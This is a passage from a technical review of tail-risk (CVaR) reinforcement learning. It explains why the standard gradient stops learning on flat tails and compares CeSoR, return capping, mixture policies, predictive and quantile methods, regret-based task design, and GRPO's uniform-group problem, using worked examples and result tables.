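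One version trained in the ordinary way and chose the action with the best CVaR only at test time. It averaged −32 overall and −39 in the worst 5% of episodes, slightly worse than the standard CVaR policy gradient. Its estimates were based on how the agent acted in training, so they became wrong once it chose actions differently. Another version avoided this inconsistency by also choosing actions by CVaR during training. It scored −32 on both measures, the same as the standard method. According to Greenberg and colleagues, this is because it still judged actions by their lowest returns, without separating difficult conditions from poor choices.

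That evidence comes from one algorithm in one small maze, and the escape theorem applies only to policy gradients. Other work suggests that the problem is not inherent in CVaR. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a distributional method can find a policy whose CVaR is arbitrarily close to the best possible. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) presents another value-based method, which converges without a carefully chosen starting point. Its experiments cover only problems small enough to store each state's value in a table, so they do not show whether a neural network trained on sampled episodes would also avoid the flat tail.

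## Starting broad and narrowing to the worst cases

Blindness to success occurs when a tail-risk method keeps so few episodes that the good ones never reach the optimiser. One remedy is to keep more episodes early in training. *EPOpt* (2016), which trains a policy across simulators with randomly varied parameters, used every episode for the first few updates and then switched to the worst fraction. It started with every episode because discarding them too early might limit the exploration needed to find good ones. Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), narrows the selection gradually and adds a sampler that makes the training conditions harder.

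### The schedule

Soft-risk scheduling replaces the fixed risk level α with a temporary one, α′, which falls in a straight line from 1 to α and then stays there:

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(ρM))

Here m is the number of the current update, M is the total number of updates, and ρ is the fraction of training over which the narrowing happens. In the Guarded Maze, α was 5%, M was 250 and ρ was 80%, so α′ reached 5% at the 200th update and the last 50 updates used the true objective. At the 100th update, α′ was 1 − 0.95 × 100/200 = 0.525. With 400 episodes and no special sampling, that update would use the worst 210 episodes, where the standard method would use the worst 20. Each update up to the 200th would use about two fewer episodes than the one before.

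The rest of the update stays the same, so each selected episode still has a weight of R − q, where q is now the return at the α′ cut-off. When α′ is 1, q is the highest return in the batch, so no episode gets a positive weight, but the update penalises good episodes least. If the best return in the maze is 10, a long-path episode that returns 2 has a weight of −8, and an episode that never arrives and returns −32 has a weight of −42. Because probabilities must sum to one, the long path becomes more likely and never arriving becomes less likely. On average, the update at α′ = 1 is the same as ordinary policy gradient.

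The gradient disappears only if the flat tail is wider than α′. When α′ is 1, that would require every episode to have the same return. In the maze, the standard method stalled after about ten updates. After the same number of updates, α′ is still about 0.95, so a flat tail would stop learning only if it covered more than 95% of episodes.

This protection weakens as α′ falls. At the 30th update α′ is 0.86, and by then as many as 90% of the standard method's episodes had the same return. An agent on the schedule would also get stuck in that state. The schedule helps because the earlier updates steer the agent away from it. The share of episodes that end in identical failures also has to keep shrinking faster than α′ does. If it is still 10% at the 190th update, the gradient disappears again.

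### The cross-entropy sampler

When α′ is close to 1, training favours whatever does best on average, which in the maze is the risky short path. CeSoR counters this by making conditions worse than normal. The developer chooses which conditions the sampler may change. In the maze, these were the probability that a guard is present (normally 20%) and the guard's average fee (normally 32 points). The sampler has no information about what these numbers mean or whether higher values are bad.

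Each update has four steps:

1. Run 80 episodes under the original conditions and 320 under the sampler's current conditions.
2. Take the worst 20% of the whole batch, or more if many episodes fall below the worst-5% cut-off for the original conditions.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the guard's presence and fee in those episodes.
4. Use these averages as the sampler's settings for the next batch.

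If most of the worst episodes had a guard, the next batch has more guards. Over several batches, the sampler moves towards the conditions that produce the worst 5% of outcomes. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy between its own distribution and that of the worst episodes, which is why the method is named after cross-entropy. Using the worst 20% of episodes makes each step less noisy than using the worst 5%.

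The cut-off q comes from the 80 episodes run under the original conditions, so the sampler's choices do not distort it. These episodes also keep the full range of conditions in the data, in case a change in the agent's behaviour makes a different condition dangerous.

CeSoR corrects for the altered conditions by multiplying each episode's contribution by an importance weight, the probability of its conditions in the original environment divided by their probability under the sampler. If we ignore the size of the fee and the sampler has raised the chance of a guard from 20% to 80%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and one without a guard gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. Greenberg and colleagues clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability.

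They argue that the sampler preserves risk aversion while α′ is high. But if the weights corrected the sampling exactly, harder conditions would make the update less noisy without changing its average, so training at an α′ of 1 would still favour the short path. Clipping may partly explain the effect they describe, because it makes the correction incomplete.

This example is not from the paper. Suppose the sampler has raised the chance of a guard to 90%. Exact weights would bring guarded episodes back to 20% of the total weight. But clipping cuts the weight of an unguarded episode from 8 to 5, so in a batch of 80 original and 320 altered episodes, guarded episodes end up with about 26% of the total weight. Without a guard, the short path is about 8 points better than the long one, and a guard takes away 32 points on average, so the two paths break even when guarded episodes have 25% of the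 weight. Clipping alone is therefore enough to make the long path slightly better on average.

### What each part contributes in the maze

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only the schedule and with only the sampler.

| Method | Good episodes reach the optimiser | Harder conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | No | No | Never arrives |
| Sampler alone | No | Yes | Same failure as the standard method |
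| Schedule alone | Yes | No | Short path |
| Both (CeSoR) | Yes | Yes | Long path |

The sampler alone failed because adding guards makes bad episodes more common without bringing any long-path episodes into the worst 5%. With the schedule alone, the optimiser did receive these successful long-path episodes, but without the hard conditions the agent lost its risk aversion and learned the short path anyway.

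For most of that run, the objective probably favoured the long path. A short-path episode returns about 10 points without a guard, and the fee averages 6.4 points over all episodes. For α′ above 0.2, the worst fraction α′ of short-path episodes therefore averages about 10 − 6.4/α′ points. This drops below the long path's 2 points once α′ is less than about 0.8, at roughly the 42nd of the 250 updates. But by then the agent had already learned to prefer the short path, and it could learn the long path only from episodes in which it took that path. According to Greenberg and colleagues, by the time α′ was low enough for the agent to learn to avoid the short path, it had stopped trying the long one.

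With both components, the agent learned the long path before it stopped trying that path. The sampler selected high guard fees early in training. Once the agent avoided the guarded zone, the fee no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually returned to the original conditions.

### Driving and server allocation

In the driving task, the agent's car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds, staying as close as it can without crashing. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car randomly drives straight, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or brakes hard. The chance of hard braking is only 0.2% each time, so it happens in about 4% of episodes. The agent acts twice a second and sees the leading car with a 0.7-second delay, which represents human reaction time. It loses points for, among other things, falling too far behind, leaving the lane or the road, and colliding.

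Greenberg and colleagues set α to 1%, so the standard method selected just four of the 400 episodes in each batch. Training lasted 500 updates, and all the agents started with six-second episodes that gradually became longer. CeSoR's sampler controlled the probabilities of the leader's five actions and learned to produce more turns and emergency stops.

CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the baselines. The standard method did worse on this measure than ordinary training, which does not optimise it. The agent from ordinary training had rare collisions, and the agent from the standard method stayed too far back. The CeSoR agent avoided the collisions by staying moderately farther back than the ordinary agent, and it accelerated and braked less often.

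In the server task, each episode simulates an hour of user requests, which normally arrive at about three per second. Once a minute, the agent can add or remove one server, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The agent loses reward for running servers and for the time users spend waiting. About once in 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the arrival rate, which then falls back over several minutes. A batch of 400 ordinary episodes contains five or six of these peaks on average, so with α again at 1%, the worst four episodes will mostly be ones with a peak.

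| CeSoR compared with | Cost in the worst 1% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44% lower | 7% higher |
| Standard tail-risk training | 17% lower | 33% lower |

The ordinary agent normally ran four servers, the minimum that can keep up with usual demand. The CeSoR agent ran one extra, which gave it most of the protection it needed because it could add more servers during a peak.

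This was the sampler's hardest task because it could change only how often peaks occurred, and the ideal training episode has exactly one. At an average of one peak per episode, about 37% of episodes would have none and 26% would have two or more. The sampler had trouble matching the worst 1% of outcomes, but CeSoR still did better than both alternatives. Greenberg and colleagues also varied the share of bad episodes used to update the sampler from 5% to 30%. This made little difference in the maze and driving tasks, but at 30% the sampler failed in the server task.

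In both tasks, removing either the schedule or the sampler made both the average and the worst 1% worse, so the benefit of combining them is not limited to the maze. However, the confidence intervals on the training curves come from resampling episodes, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

### The risk-neutral trap

Mead and colleagues object that an agent trained first to maximise the average can get stuck on the policy it learns. If the best policy on average is very different from the best one for the worst cases, gradually changing the objective may not move the agent from one to the other.

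They did not test this objection against soft-risk scheduling or CeSoR, but the maze results support it. The schedule alone led to the short path, as did starting the standard method from an ordinary trained policy. The full method, CeSoR, avoided that path, so the objection is much stronger against the schedule alone than against CeSoR.

It is unclear how well CeSoR would do in the harder maze that Mead and colleagues built, which has no limit on step costs. In that maze, never reaching the goal is far worse than taking the short path, so an agent is more likely to settle on the short path and keep taking it. Their own method, return capping, also settled on the short path when they set its threshold too high.

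The trap also seems to depend on how much the two objectives conflict. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a method that blends a policy trained on average return with a second, adjustable policy. The method has no schedule, but it also starts from average performance. In a simulated lunar landing, landing on the right added a random reward that averaged zero, so a cautious agent lost nothing on average by landing on the left. The blended policy landed on the left more often than ordinary training did, with a similar average return. Mead and colleagues then added a 70-point bonus for landing on the right, so landing on the left lowered the average return. With this change, the same method converged to the risk-neutral policy.

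Greenberg and colleagues' proof that CeSoR converges under certain conditions does not rule out this trap. It covers the final phase, after α′ has reached α, and guarantees only that the policy settles at a stable point of the true objective, which may not be the best one. It also assumes continuous returns, which excludes flat tails.

### Adaptive schedules and later work

The straight-line schedule is a heuristic that narrows at the same speed whether or not the agent has learned anything. An adaptive schedule could, for example, measure the share of episodes tied at the lowest return and keep α′ safely above it. This would keep a flat tail from stopping training, but it wouldn't prevent the risk-neutral trap, because an agent on the short path has varied returns and the schedule would keep narrowing. Greenberg and colleagues left adaptive scheduling to future work, noting that the schedule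 most likely to prevent blindness would need tighter probability bounds than theirs.

Jeong and Hong's recent method for deciding when to exercise a financial option also starts at a risk level of 1 and gradually lowers it to the target. Across 24 settings, it had the highest average CVaR of the tail-risk methods they tested.

It achieved this without a sampler for hard conditions, probably because exercising an option does not affect the market in the model. The method can therefore calculate what the agent would have earned by stopping at any other time on the same price path. Because it compares good and bad choices under identical conditions, a lucky market does not make a risky choice look good. In the maze, by contrast, an agent that takes the short path learns nothing about how the long path would have gone that day.

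Most tasks are more like the maze, where the sampler is harder to do without. But it works only if developers can control the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere, for example by choosing the roads and hours in which a self-driving car collects data. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their comparison because of this requirement, and *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* also notes that CeSoR may be difficult to apply to most of the paper's tasks. The developer also has to choose a suitable family of distributions over those conditions. If each distribution in the family has only one peak, the sampler cannot concentrate on two unrelated dangers at once.

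Some later work still over-samples hard cases but does not narrow to them gradually. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that must adapt to unfamiliar tasks, such as running with a heavier body. Its method, RoML, over-samples the tasks on which the agent does worst and trains on every episode it runs. RoML does not use importance weights to cancel the over-sampling in the agent's update, so the harder mix of tasks directly changes what the agent learns.

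RoML improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 simulated-robot experiments, each repeated 30 times. The gains over the same algorithm without RoML ranged from almost nothing to about 17%. The overall average also rose slightly in five experiments. A version that ran ordinary tasks and kept only the worst 5% failed to learn in every experiment with a simulated cheetah. CeSoR, which was not designed for agents that adapt to new tasks, also scored below both ordinary baselines in all six cheetah environments.

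*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) applies a similar approach to walking robots. A model predicts which conditions are likely to endanger the robot, and training shifts towards them. The reward and the learning algorithm's loss stay the same, so the method makes the conditions harder without discarding episodes in which the robot performs well.

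## Keeping every episode while still optimising the worst cases

Return capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, trains on every episode throughout training. It replaces each return R with min(R, C), so that any return above the cap C counts as C, and maximises the average. Soft-risk scheduling, by contrast, sets the tail-risk objective aside early in training so that the optimiser can learn from good episodes, and CeSoR also needs control over the training conditions.

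The agent can then raise the capped average only by improving episodes that fall below the cap. Capping also removes much of the reward for luck. In the original Guarded Maze, a cap of 2 (about what the long path returns) makes a lucky short-path episode count no more than a long-path one. Most of the guard's fee still counts, so the short path averages about −3. By this rough calculation, the long path is better at any cap below about 8, even though the guard appears no more often than usual.

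### Why the right cap gives the right policy

Mead and colleagues prove that if C equals the α-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, then any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR. The proof puts a limit on each of two groups of episodes:

- **The worst fraction α.** Capping never raises a return, so these episodes add at most α times the policy's CVaR, which is at most α times the best possible CVaR.
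- **The rest.** No capped return exceeds C, so these episodes add at most (1 − α) × C.

The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits. Its worst returns are at or below C, so the cap doesn't change them, and its other returns all count as C. If α is 5%, the best CVaR is −7 and C is −4, the highest possible capped average is 0.05 × (−7) + 0.95 × (−4) = −4.15. A policy can reach −4.15 only by reaching both limits, so any policy that does must have a CVaR of −7.

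Luo and Delage connect capping to a standard formula for CVaR:

CVaR = the maximum over y of [y − (1/α) × average of max(y − R, 0)]

The maximum occurs when y is the policy's own α-quantile. Setting y to the cap instead gives C − (C − capped average)/α, which never exceeds the true CVaR. Raising the capped average therefore raises a lower bound on CVaR, but the bound may be loose if the cap is far from the policy's quantile. The method becomes ordinary training if the cap is very high, and if it is very low, the agent has no reason to improve once all its episodes reach it.

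Developers do not know the best policy's quantile in advance, so the method estimates it from the current agent. After each update, it moves the cap part of the way towards q, the α-quantile of the latest batch:

C ← C + η(q − C)

If the result is below a minimum cap chosen by the developer, the method uses the minimum instead. The step size η ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in the experiments. With η = 0.2, a cap of −20 and a batch quantile of −10 give a new cap of −18. Moving the cap gradually smooths out the noise in estimating a quantile from one batch.

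### How capping relates to the standard method

If the cap itself serves as the baseline, each episode has a weight of

min(R, C) − C = R − C if R ≤ C, and 0 otherwise

When C equals q, these are the weights in the standard CVaR gradient, apart from the constant factor 1/α. The standard method is therefore return capping with the cap as its baseline, and it discards good episodes because that baseline gives them a weight of zero.

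Return capping can use a lower baseline because it keeps every episode, so the scores average to zero and any constant baseline gives the same average update. In their Tetris experiment, Tamar and colleagues subtracted the average return to reduce noise when training the ordinary agent. Subtracting the average capped return also reduces noise for a tail-risk agent, and it gives successes a positive weight.

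Suppose α is 20% and a batch of ten episodes has two returns of −32 and eight of −20 or more. The cut-off is −32, so the standard method gives every episode a weight of zero. A minimum cap of −20 prevents this, because two of the capped returns are then −32 and the other eight are −20, with an average of −22.4.

| Cap | Baseline | Weight of the two worst | Weight of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
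| −32 | Cap or average | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | Cap | −12 | 0 |
| −20 | Average, −22.4 | −9.6 | +2.4 |

The higher cap restores the gradient with either baseline. Using the average as the baseline instead of the cap lets the eight successes contribute directly to the update, but it doesn't change the update's average direction. All eight successes get the same weight whether they returned −20 or +10, so the agent still doesn't learn which was best.

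The lower baseline reduces noise, but less than one might expect. For choices that don't affect the return, the variance is proportional to the average squared weight, which falls by 20%, from 28.8 to 23.04. If the size of the scores is unrelated to the return, the reduction can't exceed the fraction of episodes below the cap, which is at most 5% when the risk level is 5% and the cap is at the current quantile. The large gains from return capping in some experiments therefore probably come mainly from the minimum cap and from a better way of crediting individual actions.

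### Choosing a minimum cap

A minimum cap is valid if it is no higher than the α-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, because a higher minimum would keep the cap from ever falling to the right value.

The CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum, because it cannot exceed the best possible CVaR, which cannot exceed the quantile of the policy that achieves it. A developer could therefore set the minimum by measuring the CVaR of an agent that does nothing, acts at random or has learned to maximise its average return.

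A guaranteed minimum may still be too low to help. If doing nothing always returns −32, its CVaR is also −32, and a cap at that level leaves the flat tail in place. Mead and colleagues suggest setting the minimum slightly higher, assuming that a risk-averse policy worth finding should beat doing nothing by some margin. In the batch above, −20 is valid if the best policy returns at least −20 in 80% of its episodes. The long path in the original maze would easily qualify, since even its worst 5% of episodes average −7.

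### Crediting individual actions

The cap applies to an episode's total return, but Mead and colleagues spread its effect over the individual steps. If R_t is the running total after step t, the adjusted reward for that step is

min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C)

Suppose the cap is 5 and an agent receives rewards of 4, 3, −6 and 8. Its running total is 4, 7, 1 and then 9, which becomes 4, 5, 1 and 5 after capping. Each adjusted reward is the change in the capped total, so the adjusted rewards are 4, 1, −4 and 4. They add up to 5, the capped return.

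PPO can then credit each action only with the rewards that follow it. The standard CVaR gradient multiplies every action's score by the same number, even if the only mistake came at the end of the episode.

Luo and Delage point out that the adjusted rewards add up exactly only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Mead and colleagues' settings include a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so the rewards in their runs added up only approximately. Their agents also observe their running total because the best action can depend on it. An agent far above the cap can take a loss that would put an agent closer to the cap below it.

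### Results for return capping

Mead and colleagues tested return capping on five tasks, giving each method the same number of environment steps. The closest competitor was usually the version of PPO that trains only on the worst fraction α of episodes.

| Task | α | Return capping | PPO on the worst episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 20% | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
| Driving | 5% | Good route | Very similar in six of eight runs; no route to the goal in two |
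| Continuous maze | 5% | Long path in all six runs | Long path in two of six runs |
| Grid maze | 20% | Long path | Long path, after about twice as many steps |
| Lunar landing | 20% | Lands on the safer left side | Lands on the left, but very cautiously |

In the driving task, the agent chooses a route through a network of roads. Each highway section deducts 1, 2 or 18 points, for example, while each small lane deducts 7 or 8. The methods are nearly tied in the main comparison, which leaves out the two failed PPO runs. So the older idea of training only on the worst episodes can work about as well when PPO supplies the updates, but it was less reliable.

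The best minimum cap varied between tasks. The choice hardly mattered in the driving task, and in the betting game the method beat the others with all three values tested. In lunar landing, a minimum based on doing nothing did not work consistently, so the researchers used the CVaR of an ordinary trained agent instead, which took 400,000 extra environment steps to obtain.

In both mazes, the worst cap was the one the proof recommends, the best policy's own quantile. In the continuous maze this quantile was −3.7, compared with −54 for the CVaR of the short path and −151 for never arriving. The proof identifies the best policy for a given cap, but training may not find it. With the high cap, agents settled on the short path. Mead and colleagues suggest that this path is simpler to learn, so the agent stops exploring before it finds the long one. A lower cap makes the agent indifferent to a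 path's length at first, as long as the return stays above the cap, and leaves it time to explore.

### Mixing two policies

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* assumes that an agent needs to be cautious only in some situations. On a nearly empty highway, for instance, a cautious driver can behave much like any other. The method therefore combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one:

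π(action | state) = w(state) × adjustable policy + (1 − w(state)) × ordinary policy

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between states. The standard CVaR gradient trains w and the adjustable policy, using only the worst episodes in each batch. The ordinary policy learns from a store of all past episodes to maximise average return. Good episodes therefore improve the ordinary policy, which raises the agent's returns and makes a flat tail less likely.

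In a small maze with α at 10%, the researchers gave the agent a ready-made ordinary policy. Training then raised w mainly near the start, where the long and short paths separate. The standard method failed in the maze and with two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged ant, which could avoid noisy rewards by moving in one direction. Robots trained with the mixture learned to move that way, while those trained with the standard method stayed near the starting point. But both methods succeeded at balancing a pendulum away from a noisy region.

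The paper also compares the mixture with CeSoR in the car-following task, with α at 5%. CeSoR learned faster and did slightly better, but the mixture did not need control over the training conditions. Adding soft-risk scheduling to the mixture sped up early learning but did not improve the final average.

The method has trouble when caution and average performance require opposite actions, as in Mead and colleagues' lunar landing task. In the version without the bonus for landing on the riskier side, the mixture did worse when the researchers trained the ordinary policy for 3,000 episodes and then froze it. They suggest that such a policy is trained mostly on the routes it usually takes, so it gives poor guidance near the cautious route.

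### Weighting rewards by the risk of a bad ending

In *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, Kim and Min (2024) also keep every episode. They train a separate model to predict, at each step, the probability that the episode will end up in the worst fraction α of episodes. They weight the reward at that step by this probability.

The standard method effectively assigns weights in hindsight, giving every reward in an episode a weight of 1 if the episode ends among the worst and 0 if it does not. Suppose two episodes are identical for the first ten steps, after which one ends in a crash. The standard method counts those ten steps in the episode that crashes and ignores them in the other. Predictive weighting might give them the same weight in both episodes, say 0.3, then move the weight towards 1 in the episode that crashes and towards 0 in the other.

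If the predictions are correct, the average stays the same, because a correct probability equals the average of the ones and zeros it predicts. The noise in each weighted reward also falls or stays the same, because later chance events no longer affect its weight. Kim and Min prove this for individual rewards but not for the whole gradient.

They measured the gradient's noise in a version of blackjack. The agent draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and earns their sum, but it receives a penalty of about 30 points if the sum reaches 21. With α at 10%, the best policy tends to stop at about 14.2. At that threshold, the algorithm's gradient had a variance of 6.7, compared with 24.7 for the standard method. At the threshold with the best average return, the variances were 33.7 and 96.9. A version of the algorithm without the predictions had almost the same variance as the standard method, so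 the predictions account for the improvement.

The method also earned the highest return in a test on historical share prices. This result is weaker evidence about tail risk, because the objective was the average return plus only a tenth of the CVaR.

The proof assumes that no group of episodes ties at the cut-off. A tie can cause an error in the objective as large as the size of the cut-off multiplied by the fraction of episodes that tie. A flat tail is such a tie, so the guarantee is weakest where the standard method most needs improvement.

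*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) extends the idea to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Its algorithm learns the probability that the remaining return will fall below a threshold and, separately, how much those low returns contribute to the average. It also randomises the threshold at the start of early training episodes, so the agent tries both bold and cautious behaviour.

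| Task, α = 10% | Ordinary Q-learning | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sequence of risky choices | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The new algorithm closed about 90% of the gap in the first task and half of it in the second. But in the grid, the agent started from estimates based on an ordinary policy. Without them, it settled on a poor policy even with the random thresholds. Kim and Min attribute this to blindness to success. It happened even though the algorithm stores every episode and can learn from any of them, so keeping the data is not always enough. The agent also has to try a good strategy often enough to learn its value.

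### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage start from the definition of CVaR as the average of all the quantiles below α. At a risk level of 10%, these run from the very worst return up to the return that 90% of episodes exceed. Their objective is

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × average quantile over the worst fraction α

The two terms are equal for any policy, so ω changes how the method estimates the gradient without changing the objective. The CVaR term uses the standard gradient and the worst episodes. The quantile term can use every episode because an agent can learn quantiles one step at a time.

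A neural network estimates the quantiles of the return from each state. The quantile part of the update then works as follows:

1. Choose a random level between 0 and α for each episode, and use the network's estimate of that quantile as the episode's target.
2. After each reward, subtract the reward from the target. Find the level at which the network's estimate for the next state matches what remains.
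3. Reinforce an action if the chance of missing the target after taking it is lower than the current level, and discourage it if the chance is higher.

In the simplest version, if the level is 10% and an action leaves a 4% chance of missing the target, its weight is 0.10 − 0.04 = +0.06. If the chance is 30%, the weight is −0.20. An action can therefore get a positive weight even if the episode ends well outside the worst 10%.

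No one yet knows whether these quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. In two of the three experiments, Luo and Delage began with ω at 0.5 and later reduced it to zero, which leaves only the standard gradient. Like soft-risk scheduling, this schedule uses a broader signal early in training and the standard one at the end.

### Comparing the methods

Luo and Delage compared all four approaches with the standard method, using ten runs each and 20 episodes per update. In a maze with α at 10%, their method quickly and reliably learned the long path. Return capping reached high returns but did not find the long path in every run. Predictive weighting improved at first and then failed, perhaps because the neural network did not learn reliable predictions. Luo and Delage left the mixture out of the maze test because it would have started with the best ordinary policy.

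In lunar landing without the bonus and with α at 20%, return capping and the quantile method both learned quickly, but only the quantile method landed on the left almost every time. The mixture was only slightly better than the standard method, and predictive weighting failed again.

In the pendulum task, also with α at 20%, return capping and predictive weighting earned high returns but did not avoid the noisy region as consistently as the slower standard method. The quantile method earned high returns and was also strongly cautious. An agent can be cautious in this task, or in lunar landing without the bonus, without lowering its average return, so neither task tests the conflict between caution and average return that caused the mixture to fail in Mead and colleagues' version.

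| Method | Data that trains the policy | Control of the environment | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Worst fraction α | Not needed | Stops learning on a flat tail |
| CeSoR | Wide selection that narrows to the worst episodes | Needed | Did worse than ordinary training in simulated-cheetah tasks that required adaptation |
| Return capping | Every episode, with high returns cut to the cap | Not needed | Can settle on the risky path if the cap is high |
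| Policy mixing | Every episode for the ordinary policy, the worst for the rest | Not needed | Returns to ordinary behaviour when the two goals conflict |
| Predictive weighting | Every episode, weighted by predicted risk | Not needed | Failed in the maze and lunar landing |
| Quantile gradients | Every episode for the quantile term, the worst for the CVaR term | Not needed | None in the three tasks tested, but no proof of convergence for the quantile updates |

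The comparison may understate what return capping can do. Luo and Delage used a fixed cap in each task instead of one that changes as the agent learns. In the maze, they set it to the quantile of the best cautious policy, the setting that worked worst in both of Mead and colleagues' mazes. With a cap that started at a low minimum and rose during training, the agent might have found the long path more often.

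## When the training problems are too hard for any attempt to succeed

Soft-risk scheduling and return capping keep an agent's good episodes in training, but neither helps when every attempt at a problem fails, because there are no good episodes to keep. This often happens when developers choose training problems by how poorly the model does on them.

### Adversaries that build unsolvable tasks

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid when the agent could see only the squares around it. A second network, the adversary, designed each grid by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles. If the adversary earns reward only when the agent does badly, it does best by surrounding the goal with walls. Every route then fails with the same return, so the flat tail covers the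 whole task and the agent learns nothing.

Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same grids. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = second agent's return − learner's return

If the goal is unreachable, both agents fail and the regret is zero. The adversary therefore has to find grids that the second agent solves and the learner does not. Both agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so regret is highest on the easiest of these grids. As the learner masters them, the adversary has to make harder ones.

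Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case regret leads to a policy that succeeds on every solvable task, provided such a policy exists and success and failure are clearly separate. Maximising the worst-case return doesn't guarantee this, because if one possible grid is unsolvable, the worst return is a failure whatever the agent does on the others.

They then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run.

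| Adversary's reward | Success in the "Labyrinth" | Success in the "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's failure | 10% | 0% |
| Regret | 40% | 18% |
| No adversary, random grids | 0% | 0% |

In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 iterations. After they lifted the limit, the adversary that was rewarded for the robot's failures drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

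### Selecting tasks by p(1 − p)

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return on every task, which developers rarely do. Many later methods estimate regret from the learner's own predictions of its return. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates. One estimate rose slightly with the success rate. The other was so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. Using either estimate to choose training levels would waste time on problems that are too easy instead of too hard.

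Rutherford and colleagues instead select levels by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. The factor p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Learnability is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1%, and zero if the learner always fails or always succeeds. By default, their method runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains on a mixture of those levels and new random ones.

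To measure robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and recorded each agent's success rate on the levels where it did worst (a CVaR over levels). For a single robot, agents whose training levels were selected by learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with methods that estimate regret, although all the methods had similar averages over the full set.

They also tried selecting levels by 1 − p, the failure rate alone. This did about as well as learnability when they supplied only solvable levels, but it did poorly with unrestricted levels because it chose unsolvable ones. Selecting for failure can therefore work if the developer already knows which problems have solutions. The factor p in learnability substitutes for that knowledge.

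Learnability is an imperfect substitute for PAIRED's second agent, which can distinguish a solvable task that the learner has never solved from an impossible one. Learnability gives both tasks the same score. It also gives the highest possible score to a question about the result of a coin toss, even though training can't help the learner answer it.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing levels by exact regret can also fail, because on some levels the agent cannot reduce its regret any further. If those levels have the highest regret, the adversary keeps choosing them and the agent stops learning, even if it could still improve on others.

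### Groups in which every answer fails

The same problem occurs in language models that train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of policy gradient. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces R − b in the policy-gradient formula. If one answer in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the policy-gradient update. The advantages are also zero in a batch that contains only successes.

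If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. The last column below shows the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure on a prompt, using the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group | Attempts until both outcomes occur |
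|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 3 |
| 10% | 43% | Almost never | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 92% | Almost never | 8% | 100 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its returns. A group with one success in eight attempts therefore gets an update about two-thirds as large as that of an evenly split group, while a group with no successes gets no update.

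*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems, 28–45% of groups were uniform, meaning that every attempt in the group received the same return. Across 245 training runs, the share of uniform groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That doesn't show that uniform groups caused the poor results, since the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the share of uniform groups and final accuracy.

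Whether a problem is too hard can depend on how the developer asks it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly under one prompt, often leaving the answer tags empty. At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, and a run of 6,400 groups would produce about 40 useful ones. With a prompt that included three examples, the model's success rate rose to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to contain both correct and incorrect answers.

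### Dropping uniform groups and choosing better problems

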